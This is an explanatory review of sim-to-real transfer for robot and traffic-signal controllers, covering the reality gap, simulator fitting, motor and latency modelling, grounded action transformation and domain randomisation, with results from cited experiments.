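# Sim-to-real transfer in robotics and its lessons for traffic controllers trained in simulation

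## Why a controller trained in a simulator can fail in the real world

Sim-to-real transfer means training a controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical system. Roboticists use it for machines that walk, fly or handle objects, and traffic researchers train traffic-light controllers in simulated streets. A simulator computes how the system would respond to each command. No simulator gets every response right, so a controller that performs well in simulation may perform badly on the physical system.

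A controller trained in a simulator runs a policy, a learned rule that maps observations to actions. A policy might turn camera images into motor commands, or counts of waiting cars into a decision to change the lights. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds this rule by trial and error. The policy acts, a number called the reward measures how good the result was, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The early trials are close to random, and finding a good policy can take an enormous number of trials. Kadian, Truong and colleagues trained each of nine robot-navigation policies for 500 million steps (*Sim2Real Predictivity*, 2019).

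Physical robots cannot reach numbers like that. Just testing the nine policies on a real robot took Kadian and colleagues 40.5 hours, with a person watching throughout, while the same test in simulation took less than a minute. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot needed 65 hours of real driving to learn simple collision avoidance. Robots also run out of battery, and they break under the battering of random trials.

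On a live street, the errors would harm road users. Devailly, Larocque and Charlin (2020) found in *IG-RL*, a paper on learned traffic-signal control, that exploratory actions during training tended to cause catastrophic congestion from which the simulated network was unlikely to recover. They therefore trained in episodes of 500 simulated seconds and restarted the simulation for each one, which a city cannot do with real traffic.

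### The decision process

Researchers usually write the task down as a Markov decision process. Its state is a full description of the system at one moment, and its actions are the choices open to the controller. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward function scores each step. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected return:

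J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most physical controllers never have access to the full state. They receive observations, which are their sensor readings, so the full description also needs an observation model that links states to observations.

Devailly and colleagues treat each signalled junction as one such process. The policy observes the traffic on nearby lanes and the current signal phase, which is the set of traffic movements that have a green light at the same time. Every second, it either keeps that phase or moves to the next one in a fixed cycle. The reward is minus the number of vehicles stopped within 50 metres of the junction. The traffic simulator SUMO supplies the transitions by moving each car according to a model of driver behaviour.

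### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey for an *Annual Review* journal, separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Its main components concern dynamics and perception, and they define the first as

dynamics gap = E[D(T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a))]

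where T is the transition function, D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the average runs over states s and actions a in the real environment. The perception gap has the same form, with observation models in place of transition functions. The performance gap concerns one particular policy:

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

The absolute value of the gap hides whether a policy did better in simulation or in reality, and either can happen. *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot policies, reports that on a task with glasses and a wooden shelf, a policy trained only on real data succeeded in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. For this reason, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) keep the sign in *Sim2Signal*, a benchmark for traffic signals. They subtract the average travel time in simulation from the average in the "real"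 environment, so a positive number means that transfer made trips longer. A policy that fails equally in both environments has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't prove that a policy is good, and the real score has to be reported with it.

The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, because a policy's return depends only on the situations it gets into and the observations that affect its actions. Errors elsewhere in the simulator don't affect its return. Feedback also helps, because a robot that checks its position and corrects its course at every step can tolerate an error in simulated wheel speed that would make a fixed sequence of moves fail. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary for transfer.

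### How policies exploit a simulator's errors

A minor error in a simulator can do great damage if the policy has come to depend on it. Kadian and colleagues found a clear case in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the surface, and the scoring program measured each step as a straight line, even where that line passed through the wall. Policies trained under these rules learned to take shortcuts by sliding along obstacles, which a real robot can't do because its bump sensors stop it on contact.

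Sliding had a large effect on the scores, which combined success with shortness of route on a scale from 0 to 1. Policies that used an ordinary colour camera and had trained with sliding averaged 0.80 in a simulated copy of the test room but 0.61 in the room itself. When Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off in the simulated room, the average fell to 0.64, close to the real result. For policies that estimated depth from the camera image, the same change overcorrected, lowering the simulated score from 0.80 to 0.44, below the real score of 0.58.

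Nobody has to make a blunder as visible as sliding for training to produce inflated scores. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a general reason. Suppose that a simulator's physical parameters contain random errors, and that these errors favour no policy on average. Training still selects the policy with the highest estimated return, and that policy is likely to be one that the errors happen to flatter. In symbols, with θ for the policy's adjustable parameters and Ĵ for the return estimated in simulation,

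E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max E[J(θ)]

The difference between the two sides is the simulation optimisation bias. Because of this bias, a policy's training score tends to be higher than its performance on the target system, and optimising harder does not fix this.

### Early experiments with noise and crude simulators

In the early 1990s, roboticists were arguing about why controllers trained in simulation can fail on real robots. Many of them worked in evolutionary robotics, where a program breeds controllers over many generations by favouring high scorers and randomly changing their offspring. In 1992 Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked on simulated robots would fail on real ones.

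In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey at the University of Sussex tested how well controllers evolved in simulation worked on a real robot. For *Noise and The Reality Gap*, they built a careful simulation of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They evolved controllers with three levels of random noise in the simulated sensors and motors: none, the amount they had measured on the robot, and double that amount. They then judged by eye, on a ten-point scale, how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the average scores were 6.2 without noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. Light-seeking showed the same pattern.

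These were subjective marks for only five runs per condition, but the individual failures show how both too little and too much simulated noise can cause trouble. One controller evolved without noise circled its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned by quite the same angle twice, so it hit things. Another controller, which sought light, relied on the doubled noise to push both sensor readings over a threshold, which drove the robot forward. On the real robot, where the noise was weaker, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp.

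Two years later Jakobi concluded that a simulator can be badly wrong and still produce working controllers, provided that the controllers cannot rely on the parts that are wrong. He tested this with a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the Khepera had to turn towards the side the light had come from. The simulator contained no T-junction. It ran the robot down a straight corridor, then turned it ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of a second straight corridor. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening. Jakobi varied the sensor readings from that stretch of wall arbitrarily between trials, so that only controllers which ignored them could score well every time. He also varied, within narrower limits, the features he had tried to model properly, such as the response of the wheels.

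The whole program was about 300 lines of code and simulated more than 17 months of robot time in about four hours. The resulting controller solved the real maze in all 60 trials. A third of them were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

A second experiment used a camera-guided robot that had to approach a triangle and avoid a square under flickering lights. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved on the physical robot had been about 80% reliable in steady light and had failed completely under the flickering lamps. The comparison does not isolate the simulator's contribution, because Jakobi had also changed the type of neural network after the original type repeatedly failed to cope with the variation. That failure suggests that training may not find a good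 controller if the simulator varies too much. Roboticists later developed the idea of varying the simulator into domain randomisation, which means training across many randomly altered versions of a simulator.

### Four places where the simulator can be wrong

The term "reality gap" covers many kinds of error. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the part of the decision process they affect. Al Rafi and colleagues apply the same division to traffic signals, and the traffic examples below come from their work. The robot examples come from Aljalbout and colleagues.

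| Part of the gap | Robot example | Traffic-signal example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: what the sensors report | A depth camera's errors vary with distance and surface, and it loses data at the edges of objects. Many simulators add the same simple noise everywhere. | Detectors fail, or register only the vehicles close to the stop line. The simulator supplies complete traffic data. |
| Action: what a command does | Motors respond late, and gears add further delay. Most simulated motors deliver the requested force at once. | A controller may run a countdown before a new phase begins, and its rules may forbid some changes of phase. The simulator switches on request. |
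| Transition: what happens next | Battery voltage drops under load, which weakens the joints during fast movements. Simulators rarely model the battery. | Rain, snow and heavy loads change how vehicles move and follow one another. The simulator's driving model assumes ordinary conditions. |
| Reward: what counts as success | A simulator can penalise exact collisions. The physical robot has no means of measuring them. | Training rewards a simple traffic measure. The road agency also weighs emissions, safety and fairness. |

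The reward gap differs in kind from the other three. A mismatch in the reward means that the policy was trained for the wrong goal. It does not change how most policies behave after training, because they do not use the reward while they run. Simply subtracting one score from another cannot measure this gap, because the simulator cannot compute the real objective. Al Rafi and colleagues instead compare each policy with one trained directly on that objective.

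The four parts also affect one another. If a light turns green 20 seconds after the policy requested it, the traffic at the junction will have changed since the policy observed it, and the queues that follow will differ too. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes reward mismatches that arise this way, from the combined errors in observation, action and transition.

### Kinds of transfer

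Zero-shot transfer means running a trained policy in a new environment with no further training there. The term applies however much preparation came before, so it includes Jakobi's T-maze controller, which transferred after training on deliberately varied conditions. Direct transfer is zero-shot transfer without any measure against the reality gap, and researchers use it as the baseline for judging whether a remedy helps.

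Transfer with adaptation uses data from the real system to adjust the policy, its inputs or the simulator. In an early example described by Jakobi and colleagues, Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi evolved controllers for a Khepera robot in simulation. The controllers worked poorly on the real robot until they had evolved on it for a few more generations. This approach requires access to the real system before the policy works well, which is easier to arrange with a tabletop robot than with a busy junction.

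A sim-to-sim test uses a second simulated environment in place of the real world. Al Rafi and colleagues train policies in one environment and test them in another that they have altered in a known way, for instance by making detectors fail. This lets them measure each kind of error separately and exactly, without endangering anyone. But the test can only reveal the effects of differences that someone has built into the second environment, and the errors that matter most on a street may be ones that no one has thought of.

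### The comparison with traffic signals

Devailly and colleagues trained a policy on small, randomly generated road networks, then ran it without further training on a simulated Manhattan with 3,971 traffic-signal controllers. They called this evaluation "similar in spirit to what is done in sim2real for robotics", citing Sadeghi and colleagues' 2018 camera-guided robot arm and OpenAI's 2019 robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube.

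In the robotics work, the policy ran on a physical machine and so faced conditions that the simulator had got wrong. The traffic test used Manhattan's real street plan, but SUMO simulated the traffic, as it had during training. The comparison therefore depends on whether coping with an unfamiliar road network is evidence that a policy can also cope with real detectors, signal equipment and drivers.

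## Fitting the simulator to the real system

The most direct way to help a policy transfer is to make the simulator behave more like the real system. In the general recipe from Aljalbout and colleagues, engineers first build a simulation with every variable that matters to the task, narrow the reality gap as far as they can, and choose a training method that works despite the remaining errors. They then train the policy, test it on the real system, adjust the simulator based on the results, and train again.

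A simulator is a set of equations with numbers in them, such as masses and friction coefficients. Measurement can correct a wrong number but not a structural error, which is a wrong or missing equation. If a simulator treats a flexible arm as perfectly rigid, no value for the arm's mass will make it bend. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes structural errors as the hardest to fix. Engineers still leave out a lot of detail on purpose because it slows a simulator down. For example, many simulators reduce the contact between two objects to a few points or springs, although real surfaces deform and can switch between sticking and slipping.

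### System identification

System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. An engineer sends a series of commands to the real machine and records what it does, then sends the same commands to the simulator from the same starting state. A search program compares the two recordings and changes the simulator's parameters until they match as closely as possible. In symbols, the program looks for

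ξ* = argmin Σₜ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ(ξ)‖²

where ξ stands for the simulator's parameters, sₜ is the real state at step t, and ŝₜ(ξ) is the state that the simulator produces with those parameters.

In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) fitted a simulated pendulum to a "real" one, which was a second simulated pendulum whose mass and length they hid from the fitting program. They drove the second pendulum with random torques and recorded its motion through a noisy speed sensor. The program tried all 3,721 combinations of 61 masses and 61 lengths and kept the pair that best predicted the pendulum's speed one time step ahead.

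The commands have to produce the behaviour the engineer wants to fit. A motionless pendulum gives no information about its mass, and a robot that only walks slowly gives little information about how its motors behave at full power.

### Better models of motors and delays

Engineers can also measure many parameters directly. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did this for the Minitaur, a four-legged robot about half a metre long with eight motors. They took one apart, weighed and measured the pieces, and found each piece's centre of mass. Inertia, a piece's resistance to being turned, was harder to measure, so they estimated it from shape and mass.

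An accurate body was not enough. With the simulator's standard motors and no delays, training produced only a slow walk, and the real robot fell over at once. One cause was the way the simulator handled motors. It calculated whatever force would bring a joint to its target by the end of the time step. A real motor controller reacts to the joint's present position and speed, so at strong settings it can overshoot and oscillate where the simulated motor stays steady. Tan and colleagues substituted the standard equations for an electric motor:

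τ = K·I  and  I = (V − K·q̇) / R

Here τ is the torque, I the current, V the supplied voltage and q̇ the motor's speed, while K and R are constants from the data sheet. K·q̇ is the voltage that a spinning motor generates against the supply. Even with these equations, controllers that worked in simulation often let the real robot sink to the floor. In a real motor, torque levels off as the current rises, so Tan and colleagues replaced the straight-line relation between torque and current with a curve that flattens.

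The other cause was latency, the delay between a command and the sensor reading that shows its effect. Tan and colleagues sent a brief voltage spike to a motor and measured how long the sensors took to report a movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the chip that drives the motors and usually 15 to 19 for the computer that runs the policy. They then delayed the policy's observations in simulation by the same amount.

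To test these improvements, Tan and colleagues trained 100 trotting controllers in the original simulator, 100 in the original simulator with random pushes to the robot's body, and 100 in the improved simulator with the same pushes. They then ran the best three from each group on the real robot, three times each. All three groups did well in simulation, but only controllers from the improved simulator did comparably well in reality. Removing either the motor model or the latency model also made the controllers fail on the robot. They used pushes to represent randomisation in general because they found that varying the robot's physical parameters had a similar effect.

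Tan and colleagues used both remedies in their final method. They varied each parameter around its measured value, with wider ranges for measurements they trusted less. Mass varied by 20% either way and inertia by 50%. The robot learned to gallop at 1.34 metres per second in simulation and reached 1.18 in reality. The fitting required only bench measurements, not recordings of the robot walking. But it corrects only what the engineers think to measure, and Tan and colleagues left most of the simulator's settings for contact with the ground at their default values.

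They also left out some of the policy's inputs. Controllers that observed the motor angles as well as the body's tilt scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. The extra readings probably let the policy depend on more details of the simulator.

### Learning the motor model from data

The Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, which makes them fairly easy to model. ANYmal, a robot the size of a medium dog, has springs between its motors and joints, and several layers of control software that add delays. An earlier attempt to write equations for these actuators needed nearly a hundred parameters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network instead. It predicts the torque at each joint from the joint's speed and its distance from the commanded position, measured now and at two moments in the previous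 0.02 seconds.

Collecting the data took less than four minutes. A simple program moved the feet in waves of varying size and speed, so that they repeatedly touched and left the ground, while the researchers disturbed the robot by hand. Recording 12 joints 400 times a second gave more than a million samples. On samples not used in training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor that delivers any torque instantly. On movements made later by the trained walking policies, the errors were 0.97 and 5.74. The network was therefore less accurate on motions unlike those in its training data, but still far more accurate than the ideal model.

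Hwangbo and colleagues also trained policies with the ideal motor and with hand-written equations that they had tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real robot without falling. With the learned network, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, beating its previous record of 1.2, and got up from all nine fallen positions the researchers tried. They had also varied the simulated robot's masses and dimensions, so the network was not the only reason the transfer worked, but the failed policies went through the same training procedure.

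The method needs joints that can measure torque, and it corrects only the motors, not the ground or the robot's body. It also models each joint separately, which would be a mistake for hydraulic joints that share a pressure supply. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) refines such models further. OpenAI likewise calibrated its simulated hand against the physical one.

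### When a simpler simulator transfers better

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) reports a task in which extra physical detail in the simulator made transfer worse. A four-legged robot had to walk to a given point in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera and no map. Once a second, the policy chose how fast the body should move and turn, and a separate controller moved the legs.

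The researchers trained policies in two kinds of simulation. The dynamic kind calculated joint torques and contact forces 240 times a second. The kinematic kind had no forces or moving legs, and placed the robot where its chosen velocity would have taken it, unless something was in the way. They then tested the policies on Spot, a commercial robot made by Boston Dynamics, with 15 runs for each type of training. The kinematic policies reached the goal in every run, while the dynamic policies succeeded in 40% or 67% of runs, depending on which simulator was used for training.

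Speed explains part of the difference. The kinematic policies gathered 500 million steps in three days, while the dynamic policies gathered 50 million in seven. The dynamic policies had also adapted to the details of one simulator. For one robot model, the success rate fell from 49.8% in the simulator used for training to 22.3% in another that also simulated the legs.

The dynamic simulation was detailed but did not model Spot accurately, so the experiment does not show that accuracy is harmful. Truong and colleagues had to train with a different leg controller from Spot's, which Boston Dynamics does not publish. Simple measurements of the real robot did help. The researchers recorded 6,000 examples of the difference between the velocity they commanded and the velocity Spot reached, and added matching noise to the kinematic simulation. This improved the efficiency of the robot's routes by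 about five percentage points. The noise can represent errors in how the body follows a command, but not a foot slipping or a leg catching on something.

The two sets of results are consistent because the policies control different things. The Minitaur and ANYmal policies set the positions of legs or joints, so an error in the motor model affected every action. The navigation policy set only a velocity, and Spot's own controller controlled the motors. Truong and colleagues accept that learning to walk, or to handle objects with fingers, still requires a detailed simulator.

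A traffic-signal policy is more like the navigation policy, since it chooses a phase and leaves the signal equipment to switch the lights. But a city has nothing like Spot's leg controller to make drivers respond as commanded. Drivers' reactions determine how fast a queue clears, so a traffic simulator cannot safely leave them out.

### Updating the simulator after real runs

Bench measurements happen before training. Another group of methods runs a partly trained policy on the real system and uses the recordings to correct the simulator. In *SimOpt*, the method that Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced, the correction applies to a whole distribution of simulator parameters. Each round has four steps:

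1. Train a policy in simulators whose parameters come from the current distribution.
2. Run that policy on the real robot, three times in their experiments, and record what happens.
3. Run the same policy in thousands of simulators with different parameters, and measure how far each simulated recording is from the real ones.
4. Shift the distribution towards the parameters that gave the closest match.

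With p_φ for the distribution and D for the difference between two recordings τ, the last step solves

minimise E[D(τ_ξ, τ_real)] over ξ drawn from p_φ, subject to KL(p_new ‖ p_old) ≤ ε

KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The limit ε keeps each update small, because the current policy may behave unpredictably in simulators very different from the ones it was trained in.

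Chebotar and colleagues tested the method on two robot arms. One had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. It missed at first, but after two updates, which used six real runs, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. The other had to open a drawer, and after one update and three real runs it succeeded in all 20.

Starting with a very wide distribution did not work as well. In a simulated version of the drawer task, training succeeded when the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm. With standard deviations as large as 10 cm, the policy reached the handle but never opened the drawer. In the peg task, wide ranges produced ropes too short to reach the hole and pegs too large to fit it.

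SimOpt needs very few real runs, but it requires a way to track the objects and a first policy that is safe to try. It cannot correct an effect that none of the chosen parameters controls. It also describes the parameters with a Gaussian, a distribution with a single peak, which fits poorly when two quite different sets of parameter values explain the data.

A pole balanced on a moving cart shows how this can happen. A long, light pole and a short, heavy one can move in much the same way, so recordings of the motion may not settle which is correct. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, address the problem by estimating how plausible every combination of parameters is. They start from Bayes' rule:

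p(ξ | x_real) ∝ p(x_real | ξ) · p(ξ)

On the right, p(ξ) is what the engineer believed about the parameters beforehand, and p(x_real | ξ) is the probability of the recorded data x_real if the parameters were ξ. The left side, called the posterior, combines the two. A simulator can produce a recording from given parameters, but it usually provides no formula for p(x_real | ξ). BayesSim therefore runs the simulator many times with different parameters and trains a model to predict, from a summary of each recording, a distribution over the parameters that may have produced it. The engineer then gives the model a summary of the real data. The resulting distribution can have several peaks, so it can include both the long, light pole and the short, heavy one.

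For the pole, Ramos and colleagues used 1,000 simulated runs for training and 10 runs from the target system. They also tested a robot arm that moved a puck across a table with unknown friction. A policy trained on a wide range of friction values did very well when the arm could keep pushing and correct its course, but poorly when the arm had only one attempt to slide the puck to a target. Training on the posterior gave better results in the single-attempt task.

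The target systems in these tests were all simulations rather than physical robots, so the simulator could reproduce them exactly once it had the right parameters, which is rarely possible with a real system. The method also cannot recover a parameter whose effects the summary leaves out.

### Grounded action transformation

Some simulators do not let engineers change their internal parameters. Grounded action transformation, or GAT, changes the commands that go into the simulator instead, so that its next state matches what the real system would have done. Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, write the mapping as

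â = f_sim⁻¹(s, f_real(s, a))

The policy chooses action a in state s. The forward model f_real, trained on real recordings, predicts the next state that this action would cause on the real robot. The inverse model f_sim⁻¹, trained on simulated recordings, finds the action â that would produce the same next state in the simulator. The simulator then carries out â.

Suppose a real trolley has a mass of 2 kg and its simulated copy 1 kg. The trolley is at rest, and the policy applies a force of 4 newtons for 0.1 seconds. Speed gained equals force times time divided by mass, so the real trolley would reach 0.2 metres per second and the simulated one 0.4. The forward model predicts the real trolley's speed, 0.2. The inverse model calculates that the lighter trolley needs only 2 newtons to reach that speed, so the simulator applies 2 newtons instead of 4. The policy learns that a command of 4 newtons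 yields 0.2 metres per second, which is true of the real trolley. On the real trolley, the policy's commands go to the motors unchanged.

Researchers alternate between collecting real runs, refitting the two models and retraining the policy. Hanna and Stone's *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2017) used this method, known as GAT, to make the small humanoid robot NAO walk 43% faster than it did under a leading walking program. That policy had only sixteen adjustable parameters. Karnan and colleagues found that GAT often failed with larger neural-network policies, and they attributed this to errors in the forward model that the inverse model compounded. They replaced the two models with a single network, trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions that reproduce the predicted next state. The single network did much better than GAT on a simulated pendulum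 with the wrong mass, but they did not test it on a physical robot.

GAT also works less well when the same action can have different results, because its forward model predicts only the most likely one. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) replaces that prediction with a range of outcomes and includes a test in which NAO walks on uneven ground. The mapping is also limited to what the simulator can do, so if the real trolley could slip sideways but the simulated one could only roll forwards, no simulated force would reproduce the slip. *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (2023) adapts GAT to junctions.

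### Learned corrections and mixed data

Engineers can also correct the simulator's output. Aljalbout and colleagues describe several residual models, networks that learn the difference between a simulator's predictions and real recordings. Bauersfeld and colleagues, for example, trained one to predict the forces and torques missing from an aerodynamic model of a fast-flying drone. Because these networks are not restricted to the simulator's equations, they can correct some structural errors that system identification cannot.

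ASAP, a 2025 method for humanoid robots, corrects the simulator's inputs, as GAT does. As He and Xu describe it, ASAP learns an adjustment to each action from recordings of a real robot, then continues training the policy in the corrected simulator. Its developers used it for agile whole-body movements on the Unitree G1. Methods like these need recordings of movements similar to the ones the policy will make, so the robot must already perform them passably. Far from those recordings, the network can only extrapolate. Like GAT, ASAP also cannot reproduce motions that no action could produce in the simulator.

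Training on mixed data adds real examples to the simulated ones and leaves the simulator unchanged. *Point Bridge* (Haldar, Johannsmeier and colleagues, 2026) combines simulated demonstrations of tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with a small number of demonstrations on a real robot. It converts both kinds of scene into sets of three-dimensional points, which removes differences in colour and lighting. Policies trained on both kinds of demonstration outperformed earlier mixed-data methods by up to 66%. Those methods also used real data, so the gain reflects the use of points more than the mixing of data.

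Results from robot grasping show more clearly how much simulation can reduce the need for real data. He and Xu cite GraspGAN, which combined real images with simulated ones altered to look real, and needed as little as one-fiftieth of the real data to reach a given level of performance. They also cite a policy trained in simulation whose success rate rose from 70% to 91% after further training on 5,000 real grasps. That rate was comparable to that of a system trained on 580,000 real attempts.

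A network trained on a mix of simulated and real examples may come to distinguish them and treat them differently, in which case it learns little about the real task from the simulated ones. If the simulated objects move wrongly, those errors also remain in the training data, and a few real demonstrations may not outweigh them.

### When to measure and when to randomise

Real runs are scarce, so engineers need to know how many measurements are worth making before they turn to randomisation. Rizvi and Tomar tested this on their hidden pendulum. They varied the number of measurement runs from 0 to 50 and the width of the randomised ranges from zero to 50% either side of the estimate, and trained ten policies for each combination. Scores were negative, and those closer to zero were better.

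In Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiments, the average score was −771 with no measurements and no randomisation. Ten measurement runs raised it to −344, and further runs added almost nothing. Once they had any real data, widening the randomisation ranges never improved the score, and the widest setting lowered it by 165 to 198 points. They also tried randomising without any measurements, using ranges wide enough to be certain of including the true mass and length. The average was −749, hardly better than with no randomisation, because a policy that has to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on each.

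Parameters can be good enough for control without being correct. After 50 runs, the fitted parameters' distance from the true values had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64, yet the policies did about as well as any in the experiment.

The number of runs needed depends on how noisy the sensors are. Rizvi and Tomar needed about five when they halved the noise and nearly fifty when they doubled it. Randomisation did help in one case, when the real pendulum was very different from the engineers' first guess and they had no measurements.

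These findings favour measurement, but the test conditions suited it. The pendulum had two unknown parameters, and the simulator used the same equations as the "real" system, so the only errors were ones that measurement could remove. On a physical robot, friction, delays and contact can behave in ways that no setting of the simulator reproduces. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to help more there, and they cite Valassakis and colleagues, who found that applying random forces during training competed well with more elaborate adaptation when the simulator's model was wrong. Rizvi and Tomar advise measuring the parameters that can be measured and keeping randomisation for the remaining uncertainty, much as Tan and colleagues did with the Minitaur.

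## Randomising what the robot sees and the Sadeghi et al. experiment

Measurement works well for a motor because a few constants describe most of its behaviour. A camera image is much harder to reproduce in a simulator because it depends on every visible surface, the lighting and the camera, and most of these change from room to room. Roboticists who train on images have therefore relied heavily on domain randomisation, which means randomising the appearance of each simulated scene while keeping the task the same. They usually vary the surface textures, lighting and camera position, and add distractors, which are objects irrelevant to the task.

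### Why random appearance favours geometry

Suppose every wall in a simulator is grey and every floor is brown. A network trained to predict collisions there can do well by treating grey pixels as obstacles, but a drone that relies on the network may fly into a white wall. If the colours change from scene to scene, that rule stops working. The network can still use shapes to predict collisions, because the edges of a corridor converge with distance and near objects hide parts of far ones.

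In symbols, training looks for the network parameters θ that

minimise E[ℓ(f_θ(image(s, ξ)), y(s))]

where s is the layout of the scene, ξ is its random appearance, f_θ is the network, y(s) is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. The correct answer depends on s but not on ξ, so a network that reacts to ξ makes avoidable errors. Jakobi's T-maze relied on the same principle, with arbitrary sensor readings in place of arbitrary colours. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, add an argument about coverage: if the simulated scenes vary enough, the real world may look to the network like one more variation.

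A network can ignore the colour of a table, but it can't ignore the camera's position, because moving the camera changes where each spot on the table appears in the image. The network has to infer where the camera is and correct for it. One image may be enough to do this when the camera has shifted by a few centimetres, but not when it could be anywhere around the robot.

### Indoor flight without real images

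In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to avoid collisions indoors using one ordinary camera and no real images. They built 24 simulated hallways from 12 floor plans and kept three plans for testing. They drew wall textures from a pool of 200, including wood, carpet and stone, and placed lights and furniture at random.

Their network divides the camera image into a grid of 41 by 41 cells. It scores each cell as a possible direction of flight, and the drone flies towards the cell with the highest score. In the first stage of training, the network learned to predict whether an obstacle lay within one metre in each direction. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the program placed the simulated drone at a random spot, tried all 1,681 directions from there, and continued each flight for a few steps under the current policy. The reward fell as the drone came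 near an obstacle and was zero for a collision. This method needs a simulator, because a real drone could not be returned to exactly the same spot 1,681 times.

In one building at Berkeley, the real drone flew 164 metres with six collisions, or about 27 metres per collision. A version that had completed only the first stage of training collided 13 times over almost the same distance. In a second building, with narrower corridors and stronger air currents, the fully trained version flew about 14 metres per collision and the first-stage version about 8. Both versions had trained on randomised images, so the difference between them measures the benefit of reinforcement learning, not of randomisation.

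Sadeghi and Levine tested randomisation separately, on 620 real photographs with measured depths. The task was to mark which parts of each image showed free space. A network trained on nine randomised hallways outperformed both a network trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting and one trained on a realistic 3D scan of one of the buildings in the photographs. They concluded that varied images can be more useful than realistic ones. However, the scan covered only one building, so the wider range of layouts in the nine hallways may explain part of the advantage over the scan.

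On one flight the drone crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway. The simulator had contained nothing like it, and varying colour and lighting would not have prepared the network for a reflection that looks like open space.

### Locating objects to within 1.5 centimetres

Avoiding walls takes little precision. Tobin and colleagues tested whether crude random images could teach a network to locate an object accurately enough for a robot to grasp it. Their network received one webcam image and predicted the coordinates of a particular object on a table, such as a cone or a cube. Training was supervised, meaning the network learned from examples with known answers. The simulator could supply these answers because it had placed each object itself.

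Tobin and colleagues did not try to make the simulated scenes realistic. They gave each surface a random plain colour, two-colour gradient or chequered pattern, varied the lights and put up to ten distractor objects on the table. They positioned the simulated camera by eye to match the real one roughly, then moved it at random within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm and turned it by up to 0.1 radians, about six degrees. This meant they did not have to calibrate the real camera by measuring its exact position and optics. They kept the height of the table fixed, so the network only had to find a position on a known surface.

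The detector's average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real images of eight objects, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. That was still accurate enough for a real robot to pick the right object out of clutter in 38 of 40 trials. Only the detector was transferred from simulation to reality, since ordinary motion-planning software moved the arm.

Accounts differ on who introduced visual randomisation. He and Xu credit Tobin and colleagues, while Sadeghi (2018), in *Teaching Uncalibrated Robots to Visually Self-Adapt*, credits the drone experiment, which appeared four months earlier.

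### Which variations matter

Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. Without distractors in training, the error on cluttered real images rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Fixing the simulated camera in place had a smaller effect, raising the error for an object on its own from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Random noise in the pixels made almost no difference.

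Randomising lighting and texture also helped in later experiments. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid robot to open doors using an ordinary colour camera. They tested each setting in 120 trials on unseen simulated doors. Policies trained without visual randomisation succeeded in 5–20% of trials, depending on the door type. Random plain colours and lighting, much as in 2017, raised this to 66–70%, and a large library of detailed textures raised it to 81–86%. In a simulated walking test in *VLK* (2026), which altered both the lighting and the camera, success was 41% without randomisation. Training with random camera positions raised it to 48%, random lighting to 87%, and both together to 90%.

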